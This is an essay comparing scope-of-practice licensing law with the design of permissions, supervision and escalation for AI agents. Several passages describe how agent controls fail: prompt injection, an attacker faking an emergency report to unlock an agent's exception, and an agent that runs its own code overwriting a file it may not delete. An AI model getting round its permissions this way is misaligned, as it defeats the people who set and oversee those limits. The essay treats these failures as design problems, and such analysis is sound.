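# Scope-of-practice law as a model for delegating limited authority to AI agents

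## How licensing law limits what a practitioner may do

Scope of practice is the set of tasks that a member of a licensed occupation may lawfully perform, and the conditions for performing them. US states set scopes by statute, mostly for health occupations. For example, a state's law determines whether a nurse may diagnose an illness, whether a pharmacist may change a dose, and who has to check the work. Doctors and lawyers have very broad scopes, while most of the people who work with them have narrower ones.

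Organisations now give software a similar kind of partial authority. An AI agent can send email, spend money or change a medical record on somebody's behalf, and Utah has already allowed trials of AI prescribing. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do alone and when it must stop and ask. Licensing law is one possible model for that decision, but whether it fits depends on how the law works for people.

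### The state's power to license

The US Constitution leaves the regulation of occupations largely to the states. The leading case is *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). An 1882 West Virginia statute required anyone practising medicine to hold a certificate from the State Board of Health. Applicants could qualify with a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, ten years' continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or an examination. Dent had practised only since 1876, too late to qualify by experience, and the board did not consider his college, the American Medical Eclectic College, reputable. A jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $50, the statutory minimum.

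Dent argued that the statute took away his livelihood without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Field accepted that a profession can be worth a great deal to the person who practises it, and that a state may not take it away arbitrarily. But he held that a state may require skill and learning if the qualifications relate to the occupation and applicants can meet them through reasonable study. Dent could have taken the examination but had not. Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill", so the public has to rely on a licence from a body that can. The Court had earlier struck down an oath about past conduct and sympathies that Missouri required of priests, lawyers and teachers. Field distinguished that case because much of the oath had nothing to do with fitness for the work.

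The West Virginia certificate let its holder practise medicine "in all its departments", and nobody without one could practise any of it. More specific limits came with the licensing of other occupations. *Nurse Practice Acts Guide and Govern* (Russell, 2017) traces this change in nursing. North Carolina passed the first nurse registration law in 1903. Like the other early acts, it protected the title of nurse without defining what nurses do. New York defined a scope of practice for nurses in 1938, and by the 1970s every state required registered and practical nurses to hold a licence.

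### Practice acts and licensing boards

A practice act is the statute that defines an occupation, reserves tasks for it and creates its licensing board. According to Russell, every nurse practice act has eight elements: definitions, the powers and make-up of the board, standards for education programmes, the standards and scope of nursing, the types of title and licence, the protection of titles, the requirements for a licence, and the grounds for discipline and possible remedies.

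New York's act, the New York State Education Department's *Article 139*, for example, defines registered nursing as "diagnosing and treating human responses to actual or potential health problems", through services such as health teaching and counselling, and through carrying out the regimens that physicians and other authorised providers prescribe. This definition describes a kind of work and lists few specific tasks. A nurse's plan of care may not vary the medical one. Only licensed or otherwise authorised people may practise nursing or call themselves nurses, but the act exempts relatives and friends who look after a sick person, family remedies at home, and help in an emergency. The legal boundary therefore depends on the task, who performs it, and how they present themselves. Unauthorised practice means performing a reserved task, or claiming to be qualified for it, without the required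 licence.

A registered nurse's licence in New York requires an approved education, a passing examination result, and "good moral character". A graduate who has applied for the licence can work in the meantime on a limited permit, which lasts at most about a year. The permit holder may practise only under a registered nurse's supervision and with the employer's endorsement, and the permit expires soon after the holder fails the examination.

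A state licensing board admits, regulates and disciplines members of an occupation. Its members come mainly from that occupation. New York's nursing board, for example, has at least fifteen members, including eleven registered nurses and four licensed practical nurses. Boards commonly write rules that add detail to the statute. If the statute requires safe practice, the rules may require nurses to be trained before they use unfamiliar equipment. Russell explains that these rules have the full force of law but cannot go beyond the statute. When a nurse breaks the statute or the rules, the board can fine or reprimand the nurse, restrict the nurse's role, setting or hours, or suspend or revoke the licence.

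Licensing boards differ in how much they decide for themselves. *Regulating health professional scopes of practice* (Leslie, Moore and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 report covering 45 states and the District of Columbia. Boards had full autonomy in 26 of these jurisdictions and only an advisory role under a central agency in four. The others mixed the two arrangements. Courts and the Federal Trade Commission have warned that a board made up of practitioners may protect its own occupation from competition.

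### Licence, certification, registration and privileges

People use these four terms interchangeably in everyday speech, and official titles are not much more precise. The terms differ in what a person without the credential may still do.

| Form | Who grants it | Reserves the title? | Reserves the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A state body | Yes | Yes |
| State certification | The state, or a private body on its behalf | Yes | No |
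| Registration | The state, which keeps a list | No | Yes, but without proof of training |
| Hospital privileges | One hospital, to a named practitioner | No | Only inside that hospital |

The Vermont Legislature's *2020 Vermont Statutes* (2020) make it unlawful to practise a licensed occupation without a licence. Where the state only certifies an occupation, the law instead prohibits using the title without the certificate. A credential called a certificate can still be a licence in substance. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of a "certified nurse aide", who needs the certificate to work in a federally regulated nursing facility. Physicians usually hold both kinds of credential, a state licence to practise medicine and a private board's certification in a specialty.

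Licensing is the state's most restrictive option, and the National Governors Association quotes Nebraska's test for when to use it. The potential harm must be great enough to justify restricting entry. Practitioners must be highly independent and hard to supervise closely. The scope must be clear and short enough to distinguish the work from that of other regulated professions, and the acts must not be ones people generally perform for themselves.

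A state practice act lets a licensed surgeon perform any operation, but each hospital grants privileges that specify which procedures the surgeon may perform on its premises. It usually does so after other doctors on its staff have reviewed the surgeon's training and record, and it can narrow or withdraw the privileges without affecting the licence. State law sometimes relies on a hospital's internal rules. Under the Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code* (1999), a physician may delegate the prescribing of Schedule II drugs, the most tightly controlled class in medical use, only in hospice care and in hospitals. In a hospital, the delegation must follow policies that the medical staff has approved, and it may cover only emergency patients and those admitted for a day or more.

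### Nurses, pharmacists and paralegals

Nurses are licensed at several levels. In New York, a registered nurse assesses patients, plans nursing care and carries out medical regimens. A licensed practical nurse provides supportive and restorative care under the direction of a registered nurse, a physician or another authorised provider. Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, may also diagnose illness and prescribe drugs, though some states require a physician's supervision or agreement.

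Pharmacists dispense drugs that somebody else has prescribed. They act as a second check on the prescriber by looking for a wrong dose, an allergy or a dangerous combination, and refusing to fill the prescription if they find a problem. Choosing the drug has traditionally been outside their scope of practice. States have relaxed this limit in some cases, often through collaborative practice agreements, in which a prescriber authorizes a pharmacist or nurse practitioner in writing to perform listed functions. The law also limits dispensing by prescribers. In Texas, a physician's authority to have staff hand out drugs in the office does not include running a retail pharmacy.

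Paralegals research law, draft documents and interview clients for a lawyer, who remains answerable for the work. Most US states do not license paralegals, but rules against the unauthorised practice of law generally bar them from advising clients independently or arguing in court. The lawyer's duty to supervise them also limits what they may do. In the United States, courts oversee legal practice more than legislatures do. A few states, and Ontario, license people other than lawyers to do some legal work in their own right.

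### Independent and delegated authority

A registered nurse in New York may teach a patient with diabetes to recognise low blood sugar without a physician asking for it, because health teaching is part of the statutory definition of nursing. The nurse is using independent authority, which is permission to act that comes from the practitioner's own licence.

Delegated authority comes from another practitioner, who remains answerable for the task. Texas law, for example, lets a physician delegate a medical act, such as giving an injection, to an unlicensed medical assistant. The assistant must be "qualified and properly trained", work under the physician's supervision and be able to perform the act safely. A reasonable and prudent physician would also have to consider the delegation sound. The assistant may not pose as someone authorised to practise medicine, and the physician "remains responsible"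 for what the assistant does.

A physician's order is not always a delegation. The Michigan Legislature's *Public Health Code* (1978) defines delegation as authorising a person to perform acts that are within the delegator's scope but outside the delegatee's, and that would otherwise be illegal practice. A nurse who gives a drug that a physician has ordered is usually acting within the nurse's own scope, since carrying out medical regimens is part of nursing. A medical assistant has no such scope, and so loses the authority to give the drug if the physician withdraws the delegation.

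### AI agents and what it means to delegate to one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, with some freedom in how it reaches a goal. For example, a system that compares fares, picks a flight and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests a flight is not. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition and reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents coordinate and divide the work.

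*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four properties to choose which products to document. The system must do most of a task without continuous input from the user, and must pursue a high-level goal through several steps, which the index defines as at least three tool calls of its own. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation and handle under-specified instructions across a range of tasks. Thirty widely used products met these and the index's other criteria at the end of 2025. Developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them. Such a product usually involves two organisations: the developer, which builds the AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to work.

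*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as a task, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Similarly, the law of agency covers relationships in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) applies this definition, from the American Law Institute, to AI agents. The agent's most basic duty is to stay within the authority granted, and a breach damages trust even when it causes no harm.

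An agent permission is a rule, in software or in words, that fixes what an AI agent may do or which resources it may use. In practice, people often grant an agent authority in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Conventional software gives each user role a fixed list of permitted operations, but an AI agent interprets loose instructions, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) identifies as a source of its greater discretion over how to carry out a task. For example, an agent told to clear somebody's Friday must decide whether it may cancel on a client and whether it may write to the client to apologise.

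In licensing terms, an AI agent has only delegated authority. It holds no licence, so its permission has to come from a person or organisation that already has the power to act. The Texas and Michigan provisions do not cover AI agents, because they authorise delegation to a "person" or an "individual", and software is neither. AI governance might still borrow the design of those provisions.

### The argument from analogy

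Licensing law lets people use part of a profession's authority without holding all of it. Organisations that deploy AI agents want a similar arrangement, which suggests that the same methods would work for agents. That inference depends on six premises, each of which can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone who doubts the sixth, for example, could still borrow written scopes and supervision.

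1. Drafters can write limits clearly enough for others to apply them case by case. Nebraska asks for this before it licenses an occupation. For AI agents, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) separates limits on actions from limits on resources, such as a set of medical files, and treats the latter as the easier to enforce.

2. A supervisor can catch errors at a bearable cost. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control from the study of management: how many agents can one human expert oversee without tiring or missing too much? The cost depends on the task. A machine can check a formal proof, while open-ended research takes expensive human review. The premise also covers escalation, in which the agent stops and hands a case to a person with wider authority.

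3. Authority does not grow as people or agents pass a task on. A Michigan licensee can delegate only what falls within the scope of the licensee's own profession. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the name "authority drift" for the opposite case, in which the permission at the end of a chain is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one granted at the start.

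4. Someone able to prevent a harm answers for it. The Texas physician chooses the assistant, supervises the work and remains responsible. With an AI agent the candidates include the developer, the deployer and the user who gave the instruction, and each controls a different part of what the agent does.

5. Limits move on evidence. In *Dent* the Court already expected states to add conditions as medical knowledge advanced. Leslie and colleagues hold that any proposal to expand an existing profession's practice must rest on the best available evidence and stay within its members' training and competence. The counterpart for an AI agent is a permission that widens or narrows with its record.

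6. Tests before authorisation predict conduct after it. A patient who relies on a licence assumes that someone who passed the examination will go on to practise competently. A deployer who relies on an evaluation assumes that the agent will behave with real accounts and real people as it did in the test.

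## Statutory scopes and agent permissions

A limit on authority helps only if the person bound by it can tell whether a given act is allowed. Legislatures have defined health workers' scopes of practice in several ways, which differ most in how they treat acts the statute doesn't mention. Engineers who write permissions for AI agents face the same choice.

### Monopolies, exceptions and lists

Many US states start by giving physicians authority over almost all medical care. New York's definition of medicine, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *CAM and the Law Part 2*, covers diagnosis, treatment, surgery and prescriptions for every human disease, injury, pain or "physical condition". California's covers anyone who practises "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted". Read literally, either definition would stop a nurse from dressing a wound, so legislatures make exceptions for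 other occupations. In Florida's medical practice act, the section *Provisions not applicable to other practitioners; exceptions, etc* (Florida Senate) exempts other licensed practitioners acting within their own statutory scope, physicians from elsewhere consulting with a Florida colleague, and military medical officers on active duty.

A nurse's scope is therefore an exception to the physicians' monopoly. Only physicians may perform an act that fits no exception, however trivial it is, and another occupation needs a new law before its members may perform it. Hilliard and Johnson, in *State Practice Acts of Licensed Health Professions*, describe scopes as boundaries that members of other professions may not cross.

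Until 2026, California pharmacists worked largely from a list of permitted tasks. A 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists these tasks, beginning with consultation and education about drug therapy. For some services, the law also required pharmacists to follow a standardised protocol, much as a nurse follows a standing order that a physician has signed in advance.

With a list of permitted tasks, a pharmacist can know before acting what is allowed, but someone has to keep adding to the list. In slides on Idaho's professions, Adams counted the words the state's pharmacy rules had accumulated on particular topics: 896 on epinephrine (the injection for severe allergic reactions), 725 on vaccines, 1,184 on delegation to pharmacy technicians, and 1,975 on pharmacy services provided at a distance. Eleven such topics came to more than 8,500 words. Idaho's nursing regulators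 had meanwhile stopped defining every task each category of nurse could perform and instead gave nurses a method for deciding.

### Ontario's controlled acts

Ontario reserves only the acts it considers dangerous. Its *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* lists 14 "controlled acts", which include setting a broken bone, giving an injection and prescribing a drug. *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, from the province's regulator of respiratory therapists (CRTO), explains that a person may perform a controlled act only if their profession's own statute authorises it, an authorised colleague delegates it or an exception applies. All other acts are in the "public domain", so anyone may generally do them.

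Each profession then has a statute with two layers. Ontario's *Nursing Act, 1991* (1991) first describes nursing in general terms, as promoting health and assessing, caring for and treating health conditions, but does not reserve those activities to nurses. A separate section authorises nurses to perform particular controlled acts. A hospital that wants nurses to take over a new task involving no controlled act does not need to ask the legislature to amend the list of authorised acts.

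The exceptions cover people as well as tasks. According to CRTO's *RHPA Exceptions and Public Domain*, the RHPA lets people perform certain controlled acts when they give first aid or temporary help in an emergency, when they are students under a professional's supervision, and when they treat a member of their household. Treatment by prayer is also exempt.

Leslie and colleagues name Canadian umbrella laws of this kind as the leading practice for flexibility, though for clear definitions they prefer Australia's uniform national legislation. Ontario's list has only 14 items, but it still needs upkeep. The province has amended its controlled-acts regulation, which sets out further detail (Ontario, 1996), more than two dozen times since 2002. The legislature evidently did not expect the list to cover every dangerous act, because section 30 of the main act also prohibits people from treating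 or advising someone where serious bodily harm is reasonably foreseeable, unless they are health professionals acting within their scope.

### Idaho's general standard

Idaho went furthest from the list. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Practice of Pharmacy* (2024), a pharmacist who wonders whether an act is within the practice of pharmacy must "independently determine" three things:

1. whether pharmacy law, controlled-substances law or any other state or federal law expressly prohibits the act;
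2. whether the act is consistent with the pharmacist's own education, training and experience;
3. whether it meets the standard of care that a reasonable and prudent person with a similar background would provide in a similar setting.

Pharmacists use the same test to decide whether to delegate an act to someone under supervision. A pharmacist may therefore perform an act that no law mentions if they have the training for it.

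The legislature wrote this test into statute in 2024. The Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *June 2025 Idaho State Newsletter* (2025) describes how the legislature moved the pharmacy board's remaining rules into statute a year later. The 2025 law dropped fixed continuing education requirements and made pharmacists responsible for staying competent. It also lets the board discipline a pharmacist whose work falls below the standard of others in the same or a similar setting.

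This freedom makes the law less predictable. In *Message from the Board Chairman*, Jonas (2023) suggests that pharmacists ask whether they could justify a decision as good patient care and whether another prudent pharmacist would make it, and refers questions about whether an act is legal to an attorney. A cautious pharmacist may well decline to do something the board would have accepted, and a confident one may learn of a mistake at a disciplinary hearing.

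Idaho also kept some specific limits. The Idaho Legislature's *Filling Prescription Drug Orders* (2025) lists the only circumstances in which a pharmacist may dispense a different drug from the one prescribed. California now mixes the methods as well. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025) repealed several of the sections that tied pharmacists to protocols. Since January 2026, pharmacists there have decided for themselves how to provide named services such as contraception, travel medicines and vaccines for anyone aged three or over. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Board of Pharmacy Policy Statement* (2025) keeps detailed rules for compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes a medicine from its ingredients. Detailed rules are sensible there because an error can contaminate a whole batch. In the California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026), the board's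 president calls the old protocols a barrier to care. That claim is about access and does not show whether patients are as safe without the protocols.

### How a nurse decides whether a task is within scope

Nurses in the United States have a published method for this. Four national nursing organisations and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) began work on it in 2015, and NCSBN's *Scope of Nursing Practice Decision-Making Framework* (2016) applies to every licensed nurse, from practical nurses to nurse practitioners. The nurse first describes the task, then answers eight questions in order:

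1. Do the nurse practice act, other laws and rules, accreditation standards or professional standards prohibit it?
2. Is it consistent with the evidence in the nursing and health care literature?
3. Does the workplace have policies and procedures to support it?
4. Has the nurse completed the education needed to do it safely?
5. Is there documented evidence that the nurse is currently competent at it?
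6. Are the right resources available, including help if something goes wrong?
7. Would a reasonable and prudent nurse do it in this setting?
8. Is the nurse prepared to accept accountability for the task and its outcome?

A nurse cannot go ahead with a task if the answer to the first question is yes or the answer to any of the others is no. Suppose a hospital asks a registered nurse to insert a long intravenous line that ends near the heart, a job that many hospitals give to specially trained nurses. Even if state law does not prohibit it and the hospital has a policy, the nurse may still have to refuse because the course was four years ago and there is no record of recent practice. A fully competent nurse might also have to refuse on a night when nobody is available to confirm the line's position. In both cases, inserting the line would be unsafe even though it would not break the practice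 act's limits on nursing.

Legal scope is only the first question. Questions four and five are about the individual nurse's competence, and others are about the workplace. The College of Nurses of Ontario (2023) makes the same separation in its standard, under the headings of authority, context and competence. A person can have either authority or competence without the other. A surgeon who trained abroad and now works as a nurse may know how to remove an appendix but has no authority to do it. A newly licensed nurse has authority to perform dozens of procedures they have never done on a patient. The University of Waterloo's *Controlled acts and the delegation of controlled acts* therefore has researchers check separately whether a procedure is a controlled act, whether the person's profession may perform it, and whether that person has the skill.

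Authority and competence are easy to confuse in AI agents, because a login usually establishes authority without showing competence. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician who uses an agent to suggest diagnoses through a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with ordinary credentials, so the portal gives it everything a physician could see, including a specialist's video assessment. But the agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video. It adds a standard caveat that it has not used all the information, and the physician overlooks the caveat. A credential that listed the agent's limitations could have prompted the portal to ask for human review.

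### How people write permissions for agents

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do, but the instruction may be ambiguous, or the agent may follow a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or message so that the agent takes it for a command. South and colleagues therefore also want limits outside the agent. In their design, the user signs a digital token that identifies both the user and the agent, specifies what the agent may do, and can expire or be cancelled. The online service checks the token before it grants access. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the existing standard that lets users give, for example, a calendar application permission to read their airline bookings.

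The permissions in the token can take two forms. *Task scoping* specifies the actions or workflows an agent may perform, such as drafting a financial report or creating a database entry. *Resource scoping* specifies the information and tools it may use or change. The two overlap in practice, since an agent without access to the payroll system cannot run the payroll.

Resources are much easier to write rules about. They are discrete, so an administrator can list and group them, and ordinary software can enforce the rules. If a policy makes a folder read-only, the operating system blocks any change to it, whatever the agent has understood or been tricked into attempting. Formal languages for such policies have existed for years. South and colleagues acknowledge that policies in these languages grow long, need rewriting for each new system and are poor at describing open-ended tasks. Plain English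 is better at describing tasks, but people can reasonably disagree about what "sensitive data" or "private emails" covers. South and colleagues conclude that natural language is not reliable enough to be the only control.

They let people write permissions in English and have software enforce a stricter version. A user states that the agent may read and write to the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal policy, which lists the project's resources and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user then checks the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

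The example also shows how a translation can lose the user's meaning. The user excluded all financial folders, but the policy excludes only one, by name. A user who glances at the policy in 2023 would see nothing wrong. If a colleague adds "financials2024" to the project the following January, and the permission extends to new subfolders, the agent can read it. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work, and the translation step is probably the weakest part of the scheme.

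A permission also needs a default for whatever it leaves out. An allow-list blocks anything that is not on it. A list of prohibitions allows anything that is not on it. There is a middle option, in which the software stops and asks a person about any resource that the policy neither approves nor forbids. It saves the drafter from foreseeing every case, but people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading. The legal methods have much the same defaults:

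| How the scope is drafted | An act nobody mentioned | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical monopoly with exceptions | Belongs to physicians | One administrator account may do everything, and other accounts need exceptions |
| List of permitted tasks | Outside the scope | Allow-list |
| Ontario's controlled acts | Generally open to anyone | List of operations that are blocked or need approval |
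| Idaho's general standard | Allowed if the pharmacist has the training and a prudent colleague would do it | Plain-language instruction to use good judgement |

### Three hard cases

Idaho's test for pharmacists is useful to compare with the projectAlpha permission because the test relies on judgement, while the permission relies on a list. This comparison assumes that the projectAlpha agent must also ask a person before using any resource its policy does not mention.

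Suppose a customer doubts the readings from a home glucose meter, and no provision of Idaho law mentions a pharmacist testing it with a control solution. The pharmacist may still test it, because the pharmacist knows how and a prudent colleague would do the same. If the legislature has addressed an act specifically, its rule applies instead. For example, outside hospitals and similar institutions, a pharmacist may replace a drug with another of the same class only to lower the patient's cost or during a shortage. To switch drugs because of side effects, the pharmacist must call the prescriber or take responsibility for a new prescription.

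The agent finds a projectAlpha contract filed under a different project. Moving it back would help everyone, but the policy doesn't cover the other project's folder, so the agent has to ask. Asking takes a few minutes, which is reasonable unless it happens forty times a day. The pharmacist can be trusted with the decision partly because a board can review it later.

A man collapses outside the pharmacy from an apparent opioid overdose. The Idaho Legislature's *Emergency Medications* lets any health professional licensed under the state's professions law give an emergency medication to anyone, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", if the professional acts in good faith and with reasonable care. It also protects the professional from liability. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 527* (2024) introduced this provision and repealed separate sections on overdose-reversal drugs and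 epinephrine injectors. The exception applies in a broad range of circumstances, but it covers only licensed health professionals and emergency medications.

Suppose that malicious software begins encrypting the company's financial folders at three in the morning. The agent could copy the files somewhere safe, but its policy denies it access, and the access-control software enforces that policy. An emergency exception would let the agent act, but if the agent decides what counts as an emergency, an attacker can get into the folders by emailing it a false report. It would be safer for a separate monitoring system or an on-call employee to declare the emergency, and for the exception to cover only a few reversible acts, such as making a backup that the agent cannot read.

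A man asks a pharmacist to prescribe a sedating drug and reveals that he wants to keep his elderly mother quiet while he goes through her bank papers. The pharmacist must refuse, even though pharmacists may prescribe drugs of that kind, because the Idaho Legislature's *Pharmacist Prescribing* (2025) allows a prescription only for "a legitimate medical purpose arising from a patient-prescriber relationship". This rule works only if the pharmacist learns the purpose, so someone who lies about it might get the drug. But the pharmacist must also gather enough information about the patient's health to make a sound decision and document the reasons, which makes lying harder.

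The agent's permission gives much less protection here. If a manager tells the agent to search the projectAlpha files for employees who complained about him and compile their home addresses, the request breaks no resource rule, because the agent may read all of those files and write the new document. South and colleagues argue that resource limits contain the damage even when somebody has tricked the agent, and this is true of the folders it cannot reach. Within the folders it can reach, protection depends on the wording of its task instructions and on whether the underlying model refuses. The deployer could also block the agent from sending anything outside the company, but that would not prevent this misuse, because the manager does not need the list sent outside.

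### Whether anyone can list what an agent may do

The projectAlpha agent has a narrow job, but a general-purpose agent can browse, write code, fill in forms and correspond with strangers, and it can combine these in more ways than anyone could list. South and colleagues themselves say that the need for clear permissions conflicts directly with the number of actions available to an agent. For a general-purpose agent, a scope written as a list of tasks would be either too short to be useful or too vague to enforce.

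Ontario reserved 14 dangerous acts and left open everything else that one person might do for another's health, which nobody could list in full. A deployer could likewise restrict operations such as paying money, deleting records, changing who has access to a system and writing to people outside the organisation. There are not very many of these, and each usually passes through a service that can require approval no matter how the agent arrived at the request.

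I find this persuasive for payments and much less so for email.

An injection is risky whoever gives it, and an observer can recognise one. The risk of sending an email depends on its content and recipient, since the same operation can confirm a lunch or disclose a patient's diagnosis. Requiring approval for every email would bring back the problem of people approving without reading. An agent that can run its own code may also get around the limit on a reserved operation, for instance by overwriting a file it is not allowed to delete. Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to harm, as with the list of home addresses.

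Ontario, too, supplements its list with section 30, which covers foreseeable serious harm from acts that are not on the list. Applying that section takes judgement about consequences. The people who perform unreserved acts can also treat only so many patients in a day, while an agent can repeat a harmless-looking mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

Limiting an agent to specific resources is a better answer to the objection than listing dangerous acts. An agent with millions of possible actions may need only six folders and two accounts, which an administrator can list in an afternoon. Reserving a few dangerous operations within those accounts reduces the risk further. Neither measure prevents an agent from misusing what it is allowed to use. Licensing law addresses such misuse with the standard of the reasonable and prudent practitioner. That standard is usable because thousands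 of pharmacists have a similar education and can be asked what they would have done. A deployer can write "act as a prudent assistant would" into an agent's instructions, but there is no comparable body of practice for determining what a prudent agent would do.

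## Levels of supervision

A practitioner can stay within a written scope and still do the work badly, so licensing law often requires a second person to supervise. A supervision level is how closely that person must watch or review the work. Review may be required before each act, afterwards, for only a sample of the work, or not at all. Nurse practitioners are a useful case because US states regulate people with similar training very differently.

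### Full, reduced and restricted practice

The usual way of sorting the states comes from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP). The definitions below are from AANP's *State Practice Environment*, and the counts are from *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026), a state-by-state list based on AANP's data.

| Regime | What state law provides | States, July 2026 |
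|---|---|---|
| Full practice | Nurse practitioners diagnose, order tests, treat and prescribe, including controlled substances, under the board of nursing alone | 27 and the District of Columbia |
| Reduced practice | A career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider, or a limit on the setting for some part of the work | 12 |
| Restricted practice | Career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another health provider | 11, including Texas, Florida and Michigan |

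Nurse practitioners have independent authority in full-practice states and authority delegated by a physician in restricted states. In reduced-practice states, the nurse practitioner and physician work "on equal or near-equal terms", according to a source quoted in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022). Reduced and restricted practice both depend on a written agreement, which sets the permitted functions and the degree of oversight. States usually leave much of the content to the people who sign it, so two nurse practitioners with the same licence in the same state may get very different amounts of supervision.

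The categories hide other differences too. A state can require a long supervised period at the start of a career and still count as full practice, because the reduced and restricted categories are defined by career-long requirements. The initial period is 750 hours in Colorado and 3,600 in New York (Phillips, *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update*, 2026). California counts as restricted even though some experienced nurse practitioners there can practise without a physician. *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026*, a guide from the insurer CM&F Group (2026), lists about 30 full-practice states because it includes those that let only some nurse practitioners practise independently. New Jersey's law of March 2026, for example, applies only to nurse practitioners in primary care or behavioural health who have more than 5,000 hours' experience.

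The classification also affects funding. According to NCSBN (2026), a federal rural health programme uses AANP's map to score states and gives them credit for promising to change their laws.

Wisconsin, which the July list puts in the reduced group, began allowing APRNs to qualify for independent practice on 1 September 2026. According to *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026), an applicant needs 3,840 hours of clinical practice as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role, with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months. The nursing board must then approve the applicant, who must also carry malpractice insurance.

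An approved nurse practitioner may still need to work with a physician. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for nurse practitioners' services only when they collaborate with a physician, and it has not said whether Wisconsin's new arrangement meets that condition. Employers can also require a collaborative agreement. The state sets the minimum level of supervision, and whoever pays for the work or hosts it can require more.

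### Medicare's general, direct and personal supervision

Medicare has its own supervision levels, which it uses to decide whether to pay for a service. For diagnostic tests on hospital outpatients, eCFR's *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients* defines them as follows:

- General supervision: the procedure takes place under the practitioner's overall direction and control, but the practitioner need not be present.
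- Direct supervision: the practitioner must be "immediately available to furnish assistance and direction" throughout the procedure, but need not be in the room.
- Personal supervision: the practitioner must be in the room during the procedure.

A scan with injected contrast dye commonly needs direct supervision, because a patient who reacts badly to the dye needs help within minutes.

During the pandemic, Medicare let supervisors be "immediately available" by video. Reed Smith's *CMS makes permanent virtual direct supervision for diagnostic tests* (2025) dates the permanent rule to 31 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The link must carry live audio and video, so a telephone call is not enough. According to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*, the rule covers diagnostic tests and cardiac and pulmonary rehabilitation, but excludes procedures with a global surgery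 indicator of 010 or 090, meaning those whose fee includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care.

All three definitions are about where the supervisor is, and none requires the supervisor to check the result. This is sensible for a scan, because the technician can see that a patient has developed hives and call for help. An AI agent may not recognise a problem, and it can finish many tasks before the supervisor joins the call. An available supervisor is useful only if the agent has to stop and wait, so agents need a rule about when to escalate as well as one about where the supervisor is.

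### What happens when states relax supervision

Research on nurse practitioners addresses two questions that are easy to confuse. Some studies compare results for similar patients who see either a nurse practitioner or a physician. Others compare care in states that require a physician's involvement with care in states that don't. The second comparison is more relevant to decisions about supervision, because a nurse practitioner could be less skilled than a physician at some task and still do it no better under a formal agreement with one.

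Yang and colleagues systematically reviewed the literature on those rules. According to Morrell and colleagues' summary, the review found that full practice increased access to care and use of it, especially among rural and underserved populations, without lowering quality. Some studies also found lower costs. One proposed explanation for the better access is that physicians who no longer supervise have more time for patients. The savings may partly reflect lower prices, since nurse practitioners are reimbursed at 85% of the physician rate.

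The finding on quality has at least two possible explanations. Nurse practitioners may be competent enough that a physician's review adds little, or physicians may not have been reviewing much, so that dropping the requirement removed little more than paperwork. Comparing state laws cannot easily distinguish between these explanations, because the laws show whether an agreement is required but not how many charts the physician read. Physicians' organisations reject the finding and continue to lobby against independent practice.

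Supervision also creates a burden that doesn't appear in patients' outcomes. Phillips surveyed nursing boards and associations in late 2025, and nine states reported serious difficulty with the supervised period that new nurse practitioners must complete. Rural areas had too few physicians willing to supervise, and some who were willing charged high fees.

None of this shows that an AI agent is safe without review. When a state stops requiring physician supervision, a nurse practitioner still has a graduate education and a licence that a board can revoke. An AI agent without a reviewer may have none of these safeguards.

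The supervised starting period is easier to apply to AI agents, and Utah's trials of AI prescribing also have three phases of review. But counting hours of practice works badly for software. Wisconsin's 3,840 hours are about two years of full-time work, but an agent running many copies at once could log them in an afternoon, before anyone knew which patients had got worse. Wisconsin's separate 24-month requirement would be more valuable for an agent because it allows time for slow harms to appear and for conditions to change.

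### Applying the three regimes to medical AI

Morrell and colleagues propose a version of the three regimes for AI that diagnoses and treats patients without a clinician's input. Their proposal responds to a weakness in how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors medical devices. The agency estimates that people report only 0.5% of device incidents. Patients using an autonomous product also can't judge its performance as well as a physician could. So Morrell and colleagues want a physician to oversee the product in use, much as physicians oversee nurse practitioners.

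They took the rules for nurse practitioners in Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida as examples of full, reduced and restricted practice, and wrote a counterpart for each:

1. Under independent operation, the product works without a physician, but only for the functions and patient populations that the FDA has permitted.
2. Under a collaborative protocol, physicians at the practice decide how to oversee the product and which of its functions to switch on.
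3. Under a supervisory protocol, a physician must review every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it takes effect.

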